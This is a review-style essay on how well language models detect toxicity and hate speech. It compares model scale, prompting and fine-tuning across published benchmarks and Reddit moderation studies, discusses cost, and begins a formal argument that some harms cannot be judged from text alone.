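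Larger models have become better at understanding text. In 2021 DeepMind compared six language models it had trained on the same text, from one with 44 million parameters to Gopher, with 280 billion. On multiple-choice questions, with five solved examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 83% at recognising dark humour (56% for the smallest model), 70% at identifying irony (54%) and 94% on general knowledge (21%). But on a test of sarcasm, where guessing would score 50%, the smallest model scored 50% and Gopher 48%. Implicit hate is often expressed through sarcasm, so in 2021 size had not yet improved one of the most important skills for detecting toxicity that depends on context.

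The argument still depends on better reading leading to better detection. If it does, detection should improve with capability, especially on texts whose harm readers have to infer. When a capable model misses such a text, it should be because it failed to make a necessary inference.

### From Gopher to GPT-5.1

DeepMind also tested its models as toxicity detectors on 10,000 comments from Civil Comments. The researchers put up to 20 labelled comments in the prompt, half of them toxic, then asked the model whether a new comment contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language". They used the model's probability of "yes" as the score. The smaller models did no better than chance, and some did worse. Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76.

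Gopher was still much worse at detecting toxicity than classifiers other researchers had trained for the task, although DeepMind had not tried to find the best prompt. It also tended to score harmless comments about Muslims as too toxic and toxic comments about atheists as not toxic enough. In separate tests on text the models wrote, distributional bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

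Gopher's result is evidence that a large enough model can detect toxicity to some extent without being trained to. It is little evidence that the model can use context, because Xenos and colleagues found that seeing the parent comment seldom changes people's verdict on a post from Civil Comments. Gopher could have got most of its 0.76 score by recognising plain rudeness.

Two years later, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues at Google (2023) tested a larger model on the same collection in *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision*. They prompted a 540-billion-parameter version of FLAN-PaLM, which Google had also trained to follow instructions. On 5,000 comments, half of them toxic, it had a recall of 0.77 and a false positive rate of 0.17. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments, was 0.805. With only the written policy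 in the prompt and no examples, it scored 0.801.

FLAN-PaLM's balanced accuracy can be roughly compared with Gopher's AUC, although the measures differ. If the proportion of toxic comments among those newly flagged falls steadily as a detector's threshold is lowered, its AUC is at least as high as its balanced accuracy at any threshold. FLAN-PaLM's AUC was therefore probably above 0.80, compared with 0.76 for Gopher. This is a modest gain, given that FLAN-PaLM has nearly twice as many parameters and was also trained to follow instructions.

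Labeling errors may make the improvement look smaller than it is. Mittal and colleagues reread ten comments that annotators had called toxic and the model had not, and agreed with the model on six. Those six contained words such as "idiot" or "Hitler" but did not attack anyone. Ten comments is a tiny sample, but if the same share held for everything the model missed, and everything it caught was truly toxic, its recall would be about 0.90 instead of 0.77.

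They also tuned a "soft prompt", a short string of artificial words whose numerical values the training adjusts while the model itself stays the same. With 5,000 labelled comments, a 62-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.951, much better than the large model did without training, despite being about a ninth of its size. Even 50 labelled comments gave a clear improvement over the written prompt alone.

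The tuned model had partly learned the annotators' habits. Its answers matched theirs more often, but Mittal and colleagues noticed that it sometimes missed nuances that the prompted model had caught. Another of their experiments separates comprehension from the decision to flag. When they added one extreme insult to the examples in the prompt, the number of comments flagged fell by 19%. The extra example probably raised the model's threshold for calling a comment toxic, rather than making it worse at understanding comments.

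The cleanest scaling study uses a single family of models. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) tested four of Meta's Llama 3 models on sorting texts into safe, borderline and unsafe, a task where guessing would score 33%.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with three examples per class |
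|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| 3 billion | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| 8 billion | 48.7% | 80.6% |
| 70 billion | 66.1% | 87.4% |

Pinzuti and colleagues found that a model eight times the size of their smallest performed no better, while the largest, with 70 times the parameters, performed far better. Adding nine examples to the smallest model's prompt improved its performance more than that 70-fold increase in size did. They also fine-tuned the smallest model to name the kind of harm in unsafe texts. Averaged over the three most common kinds, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 84% for both the 70-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt and a small fine-tuned encoder.

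The four models come from three releases of Llama 3, so the largest model's lead may be partly due to changes in training as well as to size. The task also differs from detecting implied hostility. The texts were GPT-3.5's rewrites of posts about mental health, and the unsafe ones had to include a concrete harmful scene, such as someone holding a gun, which a detector can find without much inference.

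Later models seem to have improved on implicit hate. On Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets from US hate groups, Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-4 (2023) at 64.5%. In *SoftHateBench*, a 2026 study of hostile arguments, OpenAI's GPT5-mini scored 81.1% on Latent Hatred, ahead of two other recent models at about 76%. The two teams used different prompts and may have used different samples, so some of the 17-point difference may not come from better models. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar ranking within one study. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, did best across the datasets, ahead of three encoders and the smaller Gemma-7B. Implicit hate was still harder to detect than explicit hate across the models.

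The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested it on tweets from a single day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled the full collection of 540,000 tweets, and only 0.29% of those in the samples for eight languages were hateful. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, achieved high recall only with very low precision. Perspective, the best of the trained classifiers in each language, couldn't combine high precision with high recall at any threshold either.

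The rarity of hateful tweets explains much of this result, which otherwise seems to count against the comprehension view. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, its precision is only 21%. GPT-5.1 could therefore have very good comprehension and still produce mostly false alarms on a typical sample of tweets.

The trained classifiers at least placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of their rankings. GPT-5.1 gave only a yes or a no, so human moderators could not use its answers to review the most suspicious tweets first. Tonneau and colleagues also doubt that better models can remove the problem entirely, because human annotators only moderately agree about what counts as hateful.

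### Where language models help most

Most of these tests mix texts that need inference with texts that don't, which makes it hard to see whether comprehension is responsible for the gains. Wang and colleagues separated them. They sorted comments into three types by the information needed to judge them:

- *Shallow* comments show their intent on the surface.
- *Targeted* comments, such as the one about bubble tea, allude to a particular person, place or event.
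- *Context-dependent* comments are ambiguous without their background. "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" may be admiration or mockery.

Three annotators agreed fairly well on the types, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.70 on the four datasets. The datasets are Social Bias Frames, Latent Hatred and two in Chinese.

The researchers built a system that sends each type to a different detector, then swapped the detectors to test whether it mattered which one handled which type. One detector was a BERT model trained on a handful of labelled comments. Another was a language model, GPT-4 for English and DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese, which inferred the missing background before judging the comment. It followed a written guide that the system built from ten labelled comments. The table gives the language model's accuracy minus BERT's, in percentage points.

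| Dataset | Shallow | Targeted | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | +7.2 | +15.0 | +14.8 |
| Latent Hatred | +7.3 | +12.2 | +7.7 |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | +4.3 | +2.7 | +8.8 |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | −13.5 | −16.0 | +5.4 |

The results for context-dependent comments fit the comprehension view. On all four datasets, the language model had a larger advantage on these comments than on shallow ones, although the difference on Latent Hatred is only 0.4 points and could easily be noise. For targeted comments, the same is true in English but not in Chinese. On ProsCons, the language model did much worse than BERT on both shallow and targeted comments, which is hard to explain by comprehension.

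BERT was also a weak baseline here because it had so little training. In the same study, AmpleHate, an encoder-based method trained on 800 labelled comments, correctly classified 74.7% of comments in Social Bias Frames and 66.7% in Latent Hatred. GPT-4 with a simple prompt and five examples scored 75.4% and 64.5%. Training on 800 labelled comments was therefore enough to remove most of the language model's advantage, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

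Wang and colleagues also ran their whole system with five different language models, and the more capable models didn't consistently score higher. Gemini 2.5 is much more capable than Qwen-2.5-7B but scored lower on three of the four datasets. GPT-4 did best in English and DeepSeek-V3 did best in Chinese, which the researchers attribute to each model's strength in the language. Another possible reason is that they had chosen these two models for the main experiments and may have fitted the prompts to them.

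Inferring the background also has a weakness, because the model can guess wrong. The dataset labels the comment "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as hateful, but the system interpreted it as friendly. A person who saw only that sentence might well do the same, and would be right if the writer was talking about a holiday.

### Hostile arguments in polite words

The most direct test of the comprehension view uses soft hate, which argues for a hostile conclusion without slurs or threats. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) starts with 4,745 hateful posts against 28 groups, taken from existing datasets, and pairs each with three soft versions that argue for the same conclusion. The first names the group openly, the second refers to it only indirectly, and the third also hides the hostility behind disclaimers and insinuation, in the style of a social media post.

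One base item, for example, is the statement that public institutions often ban clothing they associate with a religious ideology, and that several bodies in secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. The implied conclusion is that these women don't belong.

Su and colleagues tested twelve detectors and measured recall. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Explicit | Soft: base | Soft: group indirect | Soft: most veiled |
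|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders (average of three) | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Guard models (average of three) | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |

The gap between encoders and prompted language models fits the view that better comprehension brings better detection. GPT5-mini caught about seven times as many of the most veiled texts as the average encoder did, but only 1.6 times as many of the explicitly hateful ones.

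Among the language models, capability was a poor predictor of detection performance. GPT-OSS-20B has about five times as many parameters as Gemma3-4B and usually reasons step by step before it answers, but it trailed Gemma3-4B on all four kinds of text. So did DeepSeek-V3.1, which is larger still. Gemma3-4B also beat GPT5-mini on all but the most veiled texts. The recall of Qwen3Guard-4B, one of the guard models, rose from 28% to 71% when the group was no longer named, even though this should have made the texts harder to understand.

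The main test contains no harmless texts, so it can't show whether a model has high recall only because it flags more texts. In a smaller test that included some harmless texts, GPT5-mini was right on 72.6% of the items, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 62.3% and GPT-OSS-20B on 55.1%. This supports GPT5-mini's lead over the other two. Gemma3-4B was not in that test, so its high recall may reflect either better comprehension or just a greater tendency to flag.

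The researchers' selection of texts exaggerates some of the differences. They kept an explicit post only if at least eight of eleven detectors flagged it, which fewer than half of the candidates met, and several of those detectors were then included in the test. The explicit texts are therefore easy to detect, and the drop from explicit to soft texts is steeper than it would be with ordinary hateful posts. For the soft texts, the researchers removed candidates that a pair of encoder classifiers flagged. Neither was in the main test, but similar encoders were, so some of the encoders' low recall on soft hate comes from the selection.

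One encoder also lowers the average. It caught 25% of the explicit posts and none of the soft ones, so it barely worked as a detector. Without it, the encoders average 73.4% on explicit hate, 25.2% on the base soft texts and 10.2% on the most veiled ones, which is still far below GPT5-mini.

People also struggled with the veiled texts. Three trained annotators checked 500 examples of each kind, and by majority vote they could infer a hostile position from 85% of the base texts but only 64% of the most veiled ones. If the other 36% aren't recognisably hostile, a detector that agreed perfectly with the annotators would have a recall of 64% on the veiled texts. GPT5-mini's recall on them was 49.8%. If we assume, generously, that people would confirm everything it flagged as hostile, it caught 78% of the veiled texts that people would confirm and 83% of the base texts they would confirm. Much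 of its drop in recall on veiled hate may therefore be because fewer of those texts are recognisably hostile.

The soft texts resemble real ones. When the researchers mixed 155 of them with 155 real posts from X, annotators could tell the two apart only 57% of the time. Real soft hate is presumably just as hard to confirm.

### Is the missing piece an inference?

Su and colleagues asked whether detectors miss soft hate because they can't recognise hostility in this form, or because they can but fail to work out what the text implies. They took three small language models (Gemma3-4B, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and added to each text the unstated premise that links its wording to the hostile conclusion. Recall rose for all three models. On the most veiled texts, Qwen3-4B's recall went from 23.0% to 92.4%. Adding the general rule behind the argument as well, such as "if something causes harm,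 it should be controlled", raised it to 94.2%.

They conclude that the models had mainly been missing inferential steps. If so, this is the best evidence for the comprehension view, because a more capable model could supply those steps itself.

But besides helping with the inference, the premise can state the hostility outright. In the researchers' example, the visible text makes two claims, that groups increasing crime harm the community and that a certain group increases crime in the town. The premise is that this group harms the community. A detector could flag that hostile statement about a named group without reading anything else. With the premise, Qwen3-4B's recall on implicit hate was 92.4%, almost the same as its 93.5% on explicit hate. The simplest explanation is that the premise had turned implicit hate into explicit hate.

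The experiment rules out the possibility that these small models can't recognise hostility towards the groups in question, but it doesn't show why they passed the original texts. They may have failed to infer the hostility, or they may have inferred it and still judged the text acceptable, because polite arguments about public policy break no explicit rule. Better comprehension would fix the first problem but not the second.

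Researchers could tell these apart with better controls. They could attach the same hostile premise to harmless texts on the same subject. If the models flagged those too, they would be reacting to the premise rather than the completed argument. Researchers could also ask each model to write out what the text implies before judging it. If a model wrote down the hostile conclusion but still judged the text to be fine, it would have made the inference and missed the hostility for some other reason.

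Two of the results suggest that inference is only part of the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the soft texts for the benchmark, but when it had to judge them, it flagged only 35.7% of the base versions and 24.6% of the most veiled ones. It could evidently write an argument starting from a hostile conclusion. Recovering that conclusion from the text is harder, so the results don't rule out a pure failure of comprehension, but they make it less likely.

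Detection also varied with the target. On the base soft texts, GPT5-mini caught 84.7% of those about gay men and lesbians, 64.4% of those about the working class and 20.0% of those about elites. The last figure is rough because the benchmark has only about 30 texts about elites. GPT5-mini probably treats hostile arguments about elites as ordinary political criticism, as many definitions of hate speech would, since it is hard to see why an insinuation about rich people would be so much harder to understand than one about gay people. If so, a model with better comprehension would still miss these texts unless it was told or trained to count elites as a protected group.

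## The case that training for the task matters more than general capability

In 2016 and 2017, the moderators of r/fantasyfootball, a Reddit community for people who manage imaginary football teams, often removed comments with phrases such as "should I use" and "thinking about starting". The phrases are harmless, but people who use them are probably asking about their own teams, and the community bans threads on that subject. A program could understand such a comment completely and still have no reason to expect its removal. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, found that ChatGPT predicted removals in this community with an F1 of 0.32, or 0.48 when the prompt contained the written rules. A BERT classifier trained on the moderators' past decisions reached 0.82.

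The view that training matters most is based on the idea that labels for harm record decisions somebody made for a particular forum or dataset. A small model can learn these decisions from examples, while a prompted model has to guess them, and greater capability doesn't necessarily make its guesses more accurate. If this is right, training should help most where labels depend on local practice, and help little where almost anyone would choose the same label.

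### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, whereas a prompt changes only the text it receives. After each labelled comment, the training program shifts every weight slightly to bring the model's score closer to the label. After thousands of comments, the model relies more on the features that went with the labels, including cues that nobody would have thought to put in a prompt. Its threshold also moves, so that it flags comments about as readily as the annotators did.

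Prompts can also contain labelled examples, but usually only a few. *VASTU* used three, while Kim and colleagues trained their classifiers on a median of 17,928 comments per community. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) reported that the models of the time did not use such examples effectively to detect hate speech. Newer models sometimes do, as in the safety test where nine examples raised Llama's accuracy by 20 to 30 points.

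Fine-tuning a large model doesn't require changing all of it. A common shortcut called LoRA leaves each table of weights *W* as it is and trains a small correction to it:

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536. Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025), in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, adapted a Llama model with 8 billion parameters this way by training only about 4 million numbers.

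Such a small correction can work because the original model already contains most of the information needed. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues tested this in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers as an encoder does, but these mostly came from large language models. They trained a small classifier on the numbers from NV-Embed, a model with 7 billion parameters, without changing NV-Embed itself. On the implicit hate in Latent Hatred, this reached a macro-F1 of 79.8 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless tweets, out of 100). Fine-tuning NV-Embed as well raised it only to 81.2, which suggests that the labels were needed mainly to show which tweets these annotators counted as hateful.

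### Predicting what moderators remove

Kim and colleagues compared how well detectors predicted whether moderators had removed a Reddit comment. They used 100 comments from each of 97 communities, and half of all the comments had been removed.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on the one community | 0.90 |
| BERT trained on 60 communities together | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, told the community's name | 0.72 |
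| ChatGPT, given the written rules | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, told neither | 0.59 |

BERT's score fell by 0.10 when it was trained on many communities at once, so much of its advantage came from knowledge of the particular community. The written rules were a poor substitute for that knowledge, though the difference between the prompts makes them look worse than they were. In one prompt, ChatGPT had to judge whether moderators would remove the comment, and in the other, whether the rules prohibited it. The two answers can differ when moderators don't follow their own rules closely.

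The way the dataset was assembled may also have favored BERT. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, but the others come only from October and November 2016. A trained classifier could learn that comments about events in other months tend to be "removed", but a prompted model has no access to that pattern.

The classifiers learned some crude shortcuts. Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" (moderator) without criticising one, and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged all 50. In some communities this matched past practice, because moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing the word. But these classifiers would not suit a platform that wanted to allow polite questions about moderation.

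In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuned language models with GPT-4o, giving both the comment, the one before it and the community's rules. They fine-tuned three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on 8,000 comments from each of 15 communities. The best of them, Mistral-NeMo, predicted the moderators' decisions with 77.9% accuracy on balanced test sets, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Adding two or four examples to GPT-4o's prompt didn't close the gap.

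Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were comments it should have flagged but didn't. Its recall was 45%, against 78% for Mistral-NeMo. Their precision was similar, at 76% for GPT-4o and about 78% for Mistral-NeMo (calculated from its accuracy and recall). A stricter threshold may explain part of GPT-4o's lower recall, since the fine-tuned models had learned from data in which half the comments were removals. But a stricter threshold normally raises precision, and GPT-4o's was no higher. Zhan and colleagues also measured AUC in two communities, with realistic removal rates of 1% to 10%. Mistral-NeMo averaged 0.78 to 0.79 and GPT-4o 0.68 to 0.70, so training had also improved how well the model ranked comments. The researchers also couldn't control GPT-4o's threshold, and its recall on the same task fell from 56% to 45% between the May and August 2024 versions.

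Moderators remove comments for many reasons, including spam and going off topic, so both studies test how well a model learns the judgement of a particular group of people, rather than toxicity detection alone.

### Predicting what communities value

*VASTU*, which shares several authors with *SLM-Mod*, moves further away from toxicity by using upvotes as labels. The researchers took 75,000 comments posted in 2016 and 2017 in 15 Reddit communities on gaming, science, politics, advice and general questions. In each community, half of the comments had scores in the top 5% and half in the bottom 70%, and the task was to tell the two groups apart.

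A ModernBERT encoder trained separately for each community reached an average AUC of 0.74. The table shows how the language models did as they received more context.

| Model | Comment only | With community description | With parent comment too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
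| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o with all the context gave the best prompted result, but it scored below the fine-tuned models with no context. The fine-tuned models also gained more from the parent comment, 0.05 compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for the prompted models. This may be because fine-tuning had taught them what to look for in it.

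Reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, did worst. Asking the models to work through the community's values step by step lowered GPT-4o's AUC from 0.58 to 0.56 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.56 to 0.55. It raised GPT-5-mini's from 0.53 to 0.55, which tied with GPT-4o-mini for the lowest.

When the researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, they found that it often classed short, punchy comments as low-effort and marked comments down for swearing that the community accepted. It applied a general standard for good comments that many communities didn't share. In a simpler model trained on the same data, supportive, polite language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in advice communities but counted against a comment in gaming ones.

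*VASTU* shows that training beats prompting at learning a community's taste, but it doesn't measure the detection of harm, so it is only indirect evidence about toxicity. The researchers also ranked the comments by how non-toxic a standard classifier judged them to be, which gave an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

The gap of 0.12 in AUC between ModernBERT and GPT-4o may also partly reflect the form of their outputs. ModernBERT gave graded scores, while the prompted models answered with a label. If the researchers calculated AUC from those labels, it equals the average of the accuracy on valued comments and the accuracy on the others. ModernBERT would score lower on that measure. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC of 0.74 corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 0.68, which would halve its lead to about 0.06.

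Knowledge of individual communities also explains little of that lead. A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 communities together reached 0.73, almost as good as the 15 models trained separately, so most of what it learned must have been common across Reddit. BERT's drop from 0.90 to 0.80 on removals, by contrast, suggests that moderators' decisions depend more on the community than members' votes do.

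### Trained and prompted models on implicit hate

Singh and colleagues asked whether language models can replace traditional classifiers for hate speech. They ran their tests on Latent Hatred, HateXplain and IndoHateMix, a new collection of posts from the Indian platform Koo, many of which mix Hindi and English.

| Model | Latent Hatred | HateXplain | IndoHateMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 82% | 91% | 83% |
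| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 76% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Perspective | 69% | 66% | 70% |

Their answer is yes, but the winning language models had all been fine-tuned. The prompted model lost to BERT on both English datasets. On Latent Hatred, where 62% of the tweets are harmless, it scored 70%, not far above the 62% a detector would score by flagging nothing. The prompted model did beat BERT on IndoHateMix, where the mixed language is probably a greater obstacle than the annotators' conventions.

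The study did not test either losing model at its best. GPT-4o-mini's prompt asked for "Hate" or "Non-Hate" without defining them, and multilingual BERT is an odd choice for English tweets. Prompted models have also improved since. GPT5-mini scored 81.1% on Latent Hatred in the SoftHateBench study, almost as high as the fine-tuned Llama's 82%, although the two studies may have used different samples. None of the prompted models in these comparisons, including GPT5-mini, is among the strongest models of late 2026.

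Results in other languages mostly favour training. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) tested 14 languages and found that fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters beat every model that was only prompted, including GPT-4o. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and report that prompted multilingual models often lag behind fine-tuned encoders on real posts, though some generalise better on purpose-built test cases. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) cites a comparison across eight non-English languages in which prompt wording made a critical difference and different languages needed different prompts.

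In Becker and colleagues' own results, GPT-5-mini and a trained classifier almost exactly tied. The researchers had GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 texts that language models had written about 34 identity groups, and compared its answers with existing human labels. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.865, and TweetHate, the best of the trained classifiers in the original study of those texts, had 0.864. GPT-5-mini had higher recall (0.92, compared with about 0.84 implied by TweetHate's F1 and precision) but lower precision (0.82, compared with 0.89).

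The tie fits the training view better than it first appears. TweetHate had learned from text written by people, so its training didn't cover the conventions behind these labels, and neither did GPT-5-mini's.

In a smaller study, *Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, Boudraa, Favre and Urena (2025) found that RoBERTa-Large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, outscored a Llama model with a billion parameters by 72.5 to 70.8 on Latent Hatred and 75.8 to 74.2 on Social Bias Frames. This is limited evidence about detecting hate, because the task was to mark which words identify the target rather than to decide whether a text is hateful. The encoders had also trained on examples marked by a GPT model, while Llama had not. Some figures look unreliable, because SmolLM2, a small model, has exactly the same two scores in the table for prompting as in the table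 for full fine-tuning. The largest model tested had a billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about large prompted models.

### When the labels come from somewhere else

The obvious objection to training for the task is that a classifier that has learned one dataset's conventions will apply them where they don't belong. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when a classifier trained on one English dataset was applied to another.

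In their own experiment, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT on one collection of offensive tweets and then tested it on another. Its macro-F1 fell from 79.5 to 43.1, though both collections were in English. Testing in French lowered the score by only another 6.5 points, and testing in Arabic by another 17.7. They attribute the first, larger drop to different annotation standards, but they also counted every label other than "normal" as offensive, which put 88% of the English test comments in that class. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 46.9, higher than BERT.

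After retraining on 500 examples from the new English collection, BERT scored 51.0 on that collection, but its average score on the old one dropped from 79.5 to 43.5, with individual runs ranging from 24.8 to 68.6. When the researchers mixed old examples into the training, its score on the old collection fell by only 3 to 4 points.

Cheremetiev and colleagues' test is more informative because they trained several kinds of model on one dataset and tested them on others. All the models in this table were trained on the implicit hate in Latent Hatred, and the scores are macro-F1. DynaHate consists of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

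| Model | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN (a specialised RoBERTa) | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Jasper (embedding model, 2 billion) | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed (embedding model, 7 billion) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

On the home dataset, all five score within five points of each other. On the other datasets, NV-Embed leads LAHN by 13 to 23 points, and LAHN does about as well as guessing on DynaHate. Testing only on the home dataset would have missed almost all of the difference between these two.

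Size doesn't explain this, since Llama 3 and Qwen3 have as many parameters as NV-Embed and transferred much less well. NV-Embed's extra training may matter more. Its developers further trained a general language model to place texts of similar meaning close together, which helps it recognise the same idea in different words.

NV-Embed also scored higher when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. On ToxiGen the advantage was only 2 points, with a score of 86.7 after training on ToxiGen compared with training on Latent Hatred. The advantage was 10 points on Social Bias Frames and 18 on DynaHate. On Latent Hatred, the model scored 81.2 after training on that dataset and 66.4 after training on Social Bias Frames, a difference of 15 points. These gaps are hard to explain by comprehension, since the model started out the same each time, though the subjects and style of the texts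 changed along with the labelling.

Communities differ in the same way. When Zhan and colleagues applied their fine-tuned models to communities they hadn't trained on, accuracy on r/movies averaged 69%, well below the 77% average for prompted models. On r/askscience, the fine-tuned models averaged 58%, compared with 53% for prompted models. Without local labels, neither kind of detector was clearly the better choice. Encoders also did worst on SoftHateBench, whose polite arguments are unlike most of the hate speech in training sets.

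Some of what models learn from labels does carry over to other languages and datasets. In *AfriHate* (2025), a collection in African languages, the best fine-tuned model in 11 of 14 languages was one trained on all of them together. The gain was largest in Zulu, which had few examples of hate, at 10.8 points of F1. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained encoders on synthetic posts written in the voices of invented people, and one encoder's scores ranged from 70.9 on HateXplain to 89.8 on a set of texts by language models.

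In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) tried to separate understanding a text from applying a dataset's labelling convention. A prompted language model answers ten factual questions about the text, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is derogatory. A small decision tree, trained on a dataset's labels, then turns the answers into a verdict. This method was less accurate than fine-tuning on the dataset used for training, but it lost less accuracy on other datasets. A moderator can also read the tree to see which convention it has learned, which isn't possible with fine-tuned weights.

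### Training a large model

If large models transfer better and trained models fit the labels better, it makes sense to train a large model. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) did this in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They rewrote 36 English datasets as about 650,000 questions and answers, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on them to create HIPPO.

Across 17 tasks, HIPPO averaged 70.3 points, mostly macro-F1. Separate copies of the same model, each trained on one dataset, averaged 68.0, and the best published system for each task averaged 68.5. GPT5-mini, prompted without further training, averaged 55.3.

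That 15-point lead over GPT5-mini varies widely by task. On the five tasks that ask only whether a text is hateful, sexist or offensive, HIPPO leads by an average of 3.6 points (78.2 to 74.6), and GPT5-mini wins one of them by 10 points. On the other twelve, which include sorting sexism into a dataset's own categories and marking the exact words that annotators found toxic, HIPPO leads by an average of 19.8 points (67.0 to 47.2). This is the pattern we would expect if training helps more on tasks that depend more on a particular annotation scheme. Better prompts might have narrowed both gaps, since the standard prompt named each category without defining it.

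Fine-tuning a language model therefore combines capability with training, so practitioners don't have to choose between them, but it leaves open how much each contributes. In Singh and colleagues' test on Latent Hatred, training contributed more. The fine-tuned Llama was 12 points ahead of the prompted GPT-4o-mini and 6 points ahead of the much smaller fine-tuned BERT. Llama's greater capability reduced the amount of training data it needed. When fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, about 1,500 tweets, it still beat BERT trained on all of it. A comparison of a frontier model with and without fine-tuning on the same labels is still missing.

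### Cost per decision

A platform also has to pay for each judgement. Becker and colleagues list a budget of $15 for running GPT-5-mini as a judge. The model labelled the 16,524 texts they had generated, which works out at about 90 cents per thousand texts, or about 60 cents if the budget also covered the 7,800 older ones. That is cheap for research, but at Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day, it would cost between $300,000 and $450,000 daily.

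Small encoders need far less computing to run. The computing a model needs for each word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a model with 4 billion, such as HIPPO, needs about 36 times as much as the basic version of BERT, which has 110 million. A prompted model must also process its instructions again with every text, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ren and colleagues cite the extra computing as a reason to keep using encoders where a system must score every post, and they ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

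Training costs little by comparison. Kim and colleagues needed less than two hours on one graphics processor to train each community's classifier, and Edman and colleagues needed about a day on a more powerful one to train HIPPO. The labels can be the larger expense. Reddit's moderators had already produced them in the course of their work, but a new forum without such a record would have to pay annotators or start by prompting a model. A larger model that learns from a tenth of the labels may then be cheaper overall, until there are so many posts that its running cost outweighs the savings on labels.

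## The case that some harms cannot be judged from the text alone

"You're so dead tomorrow" is a joke between friends before a football match, but a threat when a stranger sends it. A detector that sees only the text has to treat the two messages alike, so it will get one of them wrong. Capability and training both help a detector interpret text, but they can't help it tell apart two messages with identical words.

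On the third view, no improvement in the detector can remove errors like this one. The argument has an exact form.

### The lower bound on error

Let *x* be a text and η(*x*) the probability that a use of it is harmful, given only its wording. Suppose a detector flags the text with probability *p*. It is wrong when it flags a harmless use or passes a harmful one, which happens with probability

*p*(1 − η(*x*)) + (1 − *p*)η(*x*).

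This is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest value is at one end. Always flagging the text gives an error of 1 − η(*x*), and never flagging it gives η(*x*). The best possible rule picks the smaller of the two, so over all texts no detector can have an error rate below

the average of min(η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*)).

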